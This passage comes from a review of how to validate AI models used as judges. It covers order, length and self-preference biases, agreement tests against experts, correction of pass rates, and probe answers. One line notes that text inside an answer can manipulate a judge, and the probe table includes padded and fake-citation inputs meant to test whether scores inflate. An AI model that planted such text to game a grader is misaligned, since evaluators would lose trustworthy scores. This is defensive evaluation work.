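The order of the answers affected verdicts more when the task was harder. The median share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share rose from 8% to 25%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell.

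Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before anyone deploys a judge. Developers should report kappa, show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, repeat the test at least three times, and use at least two benchmarks of different kinds. If test-retest reliability exceeds .95, they should also confirm that position bias is below .10 before calling the judge reliable. These are sensible minimum requirements, but a judge could meet all of them without anyone comparing it with an expert in the field where it will be used. The audit used general tasks and a single prompt template. It also switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, so these may do better as judges in ordinary use.

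### Long answers

The answers in those benchmarks are short, averaging about 190 tokens (words or parts of words) in MT-Bench and 450 in JudgeBench. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, whose answers average about 9,250 tokens. It contains 1,944 grading tasks with expert judgments, on material such as research reports and medical reviews. Eight judge configurations graded the answers with a plain prompt, with a rubric, with a reference and, where possible, with both a rubric and a reference.

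The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, matched the experts 67.4% of the time, and the average was 56.4%. Results on four of the tasks show how much depends on what the judge has to decide. These are averages over the eight configurations:

| Task | Plain prompt | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a long analysis reaches the correct answer | 55% | 55% | 82% | 78% |
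| Rate research reports in plain text | 55% | 71% | 63% | 70% |
| Rate research reports in their original layout | 42% | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Choose the medical review with the better insight | 52% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

A reference helped judges greatly when there was a final answer to compare, and a rubric helped with reports that have several separate qualities. Nothing helped with the medical reviews, where the judges did no better than random guessing. On the reports, guessing could score below 50% because predictions also had to match any ties. Letting the model reason first didn't reliably help either, and it lowered Qwen3-32B's overall accuracy from 57.6% to 52.5%.

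Accuracy fell with length on three of the six datasets but not on the others. Chen and colleagues attribute many errors to the appearance of thorough coverage, which often accompanies length. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The answer, about 12,000 tokens long, discussed simulation in general and included only a few sentences on the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 points, while the human score was 5.87. In another case, an answer described a different streaming technology from the one in the question, and the same judge gave it 8.85 points, while the human score was 5.37. A long compliance answer that explains the wrong rule could mislead a judge in the same way.

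### Specialist subjects

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about using model judges in specialist subjects in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 instructions in each of two fields, dietetics and mental health, on topics such as food allergies and depression. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of answers in their own field. The model judge agreed with the dietitians' overall preference 68% of the time and with the psychologists' 64%. If each side of a pair won about equally often, those figures correspond to kappas of only .36 and .28.

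These results are now out of date. In 2026, the judge in Legal Research Bench reached a kappa of .71 with attorneys. Newer models explain only part of this higher agreement, because the judge's task was also easier. It applied one written criterion at a time instead of deciding which of two answers was better overall.

A judge can also be much more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026) had several judges decide whether answers to French medical questions meant the same as a reference answer. The judges' agreement with experts varied substantially with the model that wrote the answers. MedGemma-27B, which has extra biomedical training, and the general model Qwen-80B agreed with experts most, ahead of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training the small model Phi-3.5-mini on 184 examples raised its agreement with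 experts and made that agreement vary less between the models it graded.

If a judge is equally lenient towards every model, a benchmark's ranking may survive. Leniency towards only some models is worse because it can change the ranking. A validation sample should therefore include answers from each model that the judge will grade, or at least from models of very different quality.

### Length, order and self-preference

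Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict on MT-Bench, with coefficients below .011 for all 21 judges. They warn against assuming that length bias has disappeared, because another prompt or task could bring it back. A plain correlation also does not control for answer quality.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, found a clearer effect of answer length by examining cases where judges disagreed with people. They collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, mostly from Reddit and Stack Exchange, and tested three judges on a small sample. GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 cases and chose the longer answer in 248 of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the longer answer in 248 of its 432 disagreements. Llama 4 Scout also chose the longer answer slightly more often than the shorter one, but the difference could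 be due to chance.

The same study shows why the human standard needs as much care as the judge. The three judges matched human preferences 68% to 69% of the time, and a simple linear formula with nine features also reached 68%. The formula gave coherence a weight of .59 and completeness .41, but factual accuracy only .05. These weights depend on how well each feature was measured, and many of the preferences are only votes on internet forums. Still, a judge could match such preferences fairly well without checking whether an answer is true, so agreement with them is weak evidence that it can check compliance.

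**Order.** Chen and colleagues also swapped the two answers in each pair and counted how often the judge chose the same position both times, thereby reversing its verdict. GPT-4o-mini did so on 78.7% of the creative writing pairs and GPT-5.2 on 55.6% of the medical reviews. Even the most consistent judge did so on 21.1% of the medical pairs. The usual remedy is to run both orders and treat a reversal as undecided, which would leave at least a fifth of these pairs for a person to decide.

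Average accuracy can hide this problem. Jahan and colleagues report that swapping the answers changed their judges' accuracy by at most two points, but many verdicts could still have flipped, with about as many becoming right as becoming wrong.

**Self-preference.** A judge that gives its own answers high scores may be biased, or its answers may simply be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated these explanations with human scores. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and both people and the same nine models graded the 5,364 answers. In simplified form, their regression is

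$$J = a + b\,H + \gamma\,\text{own} + \lambda\,\text{family}$$

Here $J$ is the judge's score and $H$ is the average human score. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 if a related model did. The terms $a$ and $b$ allow for a judge that is lenient overall or follows the human scores loosely. After these adjustments, $\gamma$ is the bonus the judge gives its own answers. For example, if $a$ is 0, $b$ is .8 and $\gamma$ is .25, an answer with a human score of .5 gets .40 if an unrelated model wrote it and .65 if the judge did.

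GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of related models. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The method depends on accurate human scores, and agreement among the three human graders was low by Krippendorff's alpha (.28), although they all gave the same score 81% of the time. Noise in the human scores means the regression only partly adjusts for answer quality, so a judge that wrote better answers could wrongly appear to favour them. This may have happened with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models in the set.

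The same regression could test whether DGEval's judge favoured Gemini 3.1 Pro, if experts first graded the answers.

### Comparing a judge with experts

In a sound validation, experts grade the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or one another's. Developers can use one set of answers to adjust the judge's instructions, examples and pass mark, but they need a separate, untouched set to measure its accuracy. If the judge will grade answers to new questions, Nagl recommends splitting the data by question rather than by answer. Otherwise the judge's instructions may fit the peculiarities of questions it will never grade again. The validation no longer holds once the provider updates the model. In one study Nagl cites, updates shifted a judge's severity by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

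The next question is how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that compares the judge with each expert it might replace. *BenGER* used it to compare its judge with law examiners. For answers that graders sort into categories, such as pass and fail, it works like this:

1. At least three experts and the judge grade the same answers, usually 50 to 100 of them.
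2. The tester leaves out one expert. For each answer, the tester calculates how many of the remaining experts agree with the judge and how many agree with the expert who was left out.
3. The judge's advantage, $\rho_f$, is the share of answers on which it does at least as well as that expert. The expert's advantage, $\rho_h$, is the share on which the expert does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
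4. A paired t-test checks whether $\rho_f$ is greater than $\rho_h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the cost of human work, and Calderon and colleagues set it at .2 for experts and .1 for crowdworkers.
5. The tester repeats this for every expert and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

The allowance makes the test easier than it sounds. Suppose three experts and a judge grade 100 answers. With expert A left out, the judge does better than A on five answers, worse on 15 and equally well on 80. Then $\rho_f$ is .85 and $\rho_h$ is .95, so the difference between them is .10. With a standard deviation of .438, the test statistic is

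$$t = \frac{.10 - .20}{.438/\sqrt{100}} \approx -2.28$$

The p-value is about .01, and the judge wins. If the results for B and C are the same, the judge passes the whole test even though it did worse than all three experts. That difference may be acceptable when the alternative is hiring another expert to label thousands of harmless texts. For a compliance check, a smaller allowance makes more sense, along with a separate count of false passes.

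Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Whether a model passes also depends on the experts it is compared with. Nagl reports that the judge in LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams, passed when compared with three experts whose agreement with one another had a weighted kappa of .49. That judge may be as good as another such expert, but its individual grades are still uncertain.

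Getting the same experts to grade every answer is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, published a version in November 2026 that works when different experts grade different answers. It takes three expert grades for each answer and calculates their overall agreement, $R_h$. It then replaces one of the three at random with the judge's grade and calculates the agreement again, as $R_m$. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of several hundred random resamples,

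$$R_m + .1\,(1 - R_h) > R_h$$

For example, if the experts' agreement is .60, the margin is .04, so agreement may fall to just above .56 when the judge joins the panel.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Judges passed the test in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations, or in 95 with the best prompt for each judge. About 100 answers were often enough for the test. They also checked the test itself on an image dataset with known correct labels. Eight of the nine judge configurations that were at least as accurate as people there passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

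Even a judge that guesses can pass the new test when experts hardly agree, so Omar and colleagues advise using it only if the experts' agreement is at least .2. In their simulations, a judge that followed the larger of two groups of graders also usually passed, so the test probably would not have detected the judges that never reproduced the minority reading in the Thai bar exam.

### Correcting a pass rate

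A judge that passes these tests still makes errors, and they distort the scores it produces. If the judge gives verdicts of right or wrong, a formula can correct the average. Let $q$ be the share of answers the judge passes, $s$ its pass rate on right answers and $f$ its pass rate on wrong ones. If $p$ is the true share of right answers, the judge passes $s$ of those and $f$ of the rest:

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

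Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to model judges. Both estimate $s$ and $f$ from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also graded.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's answers, and calibration shows that it passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The true share of right answers is then (.80 − .30) / (.95 − .30), or .77. For 1,000 answers, the numbers are:

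| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 731 | 38 | 769 |
| Wrong answers | 69 | 162 | 231 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The correction changes the score by only three points, but 69 of the 800 answers the judge passed, about 9%, are wrong. Anyone who acts on an answer because the judge passed it needs to know that error rate. The formula can't be used to find which 69 answers are wrong.

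**Sampling error.** The calculation treats $s$ and $f$ as known, but they are estimates from a limited number of expert grades. If the judge grades $n$ answers and the calibration set has $m_1$ right and $m_0$ wrong ones, the standard error of the corrected share is approximately

$$\frac{1}{s-f}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{p^2 s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}}$$

With 1,000 judged answers, the uncorrected pass rate of .80 has a 95% margin of error of about ±.02. If experts graded 100 answers for calibration and found 77 right and 23 wrong, the corrected pass rate of .77 has a margin of about ±.10. With 400 expert grades, the margin is about ±.06. Having the judge grade more answers would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

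The share of passed answers that are wrong is even less certain. An estimate of $f$ = .30 from 23 wrong answers is compatible with true values from about .11 to .49. Over that range, with the other figures unchanged, between 3% and 20% of the passed answers would be wrong. Adding more wrong answers to the calibration set is the best way to narrow this range.

The corrected score is less certain when the judge is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the variance of the corrected score grows as $1/(s-f)^2$. If a judge passes 80% of right answers ($s$) and 60% of wrong ones ($f$), $s - f$ is .20, and an error of two points in the judge's overall pass rate $q$ moves the corrected score by ten. If the judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, $s - f$ is zero and the score can't be corrected, because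 the verdicts contain no information about which answers are right.

**Comparing models.** The formula also shows why a judge's two kinds of error cannot cancel out for every model. In Legal Research Bench, the judge, GPT-5.4, passed about 90% of the criteria that attorneys passed and 17% of those they failed, and its errors nearly cancelled on the validation sample. With the same error rates, a weak model that met 40% of the criteria would score about 46% and a strong one that met 90% would score about 83%, so the measured gap between them would be about 37 points instead of 50.

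Correcting each score would restore the gap between two models if the judge's error rates were the same for both. If the rates differ, using one shared calibration set can produce a false difference. Suppose both models are right 70% of the time, and the judge passes 95% of the right answers from each. It passes 30% of the first model's wrong answers but 40% of the second's, which are more persuasive. The pass rates are then 75.5% and 78.5%. Correcting both with the first model's rate, $f$ = .30, gives 70% and about 75%, so the correction widens the second model's false lead from 3 points to about 5. The French medical results suggest that the judge's error rates differ between models often enough to justify calibrating it on each model separately.

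### Probes and other safeguards

Some faults in a judge show up without any expert grading. Nagl proposes probes, which are answers whose effect on the score is known in advance. Some are fake answers, and others are a real answer with one controlled change. Applied to a correct answer about the ladder accident, they might look like this:

| Probe | What the judge receives | What the score should do |
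|---|---|---|
| Empty answer | No text | Be close to zero |
| Copied facts | The question's account of the accident, repeated | Be close to zero |
| Padding | The answer plus three sentences on the value of workplace safety | Not rise |
| Invented authority | The answer plus a section number that does not exist | Not rise |
| Removed reason | The answer without the point that the admission was for surgery | Fall |
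| Paraphrase | "One day" in place of "24 hours" | Stay the same |

These tests take almost no effort, and they check the scoring formula as well as the judge. Scoring an empty answer would have shown that the formula in the Chinese and EU law test awards it .40, and scoring copied text would have revealed the flaw in the Abu Dhabi metric before the competition began.

Removing a reason is the hardest probe in the table, because the changed answer still reads well and reaches the right conclusion. A judge passes only if it detects the missing step, and the judge of the Polish exam might well have failed to do so. The size of the change matters too, so Nagl wants testers to decide beforehand how far each probe may move the score. Text inside an answer can also manipulate a judge. Passing the probes shows only that the judge withstands the faults and attacks the testers included.

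Nagl adds safeguards for the grading. The judge must quote the passage that earns each point, and a program checks that the passage is in the answer. This catches invented quotations but not misreadings, such as when the judge gives credit for a rule that the candidate states only to reject. The check also can't be used for a missing reason, because there is nothing to quote. If the check fails, the grading system is at fault, so the answer should go to another grading run or to a person instead of losing points.

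Repeated runs show how much a grade depends on chance. Nagl recommends grading a sample several times, with two judges and with each version of the rubric, and then separating the variation due to the run, the judge and the rubric version. A faulty rubric can produce the same wrong grade every time, so low variation alone doesn't show that the grades are correct. Logging the rubric, model version, instructions and every human change makes it possible to trace a bad grade to its cause.

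Nagl would send an examiner any answer that is near the pass mark, contradicts itself or takes an unforeseen approach, even if the judge is confident. In high-stakes exams, the examiner would still read every script, and should form a view before seeing the judge's grade. Nobody has yet tested whether examiners working this way would notice when the judge is confident but wrong. The method may also save only a modest amount of human grading. In one calculus exam that Nagl cites, people had to grade about 70% of the items before the combined result was as accurate as human grading.
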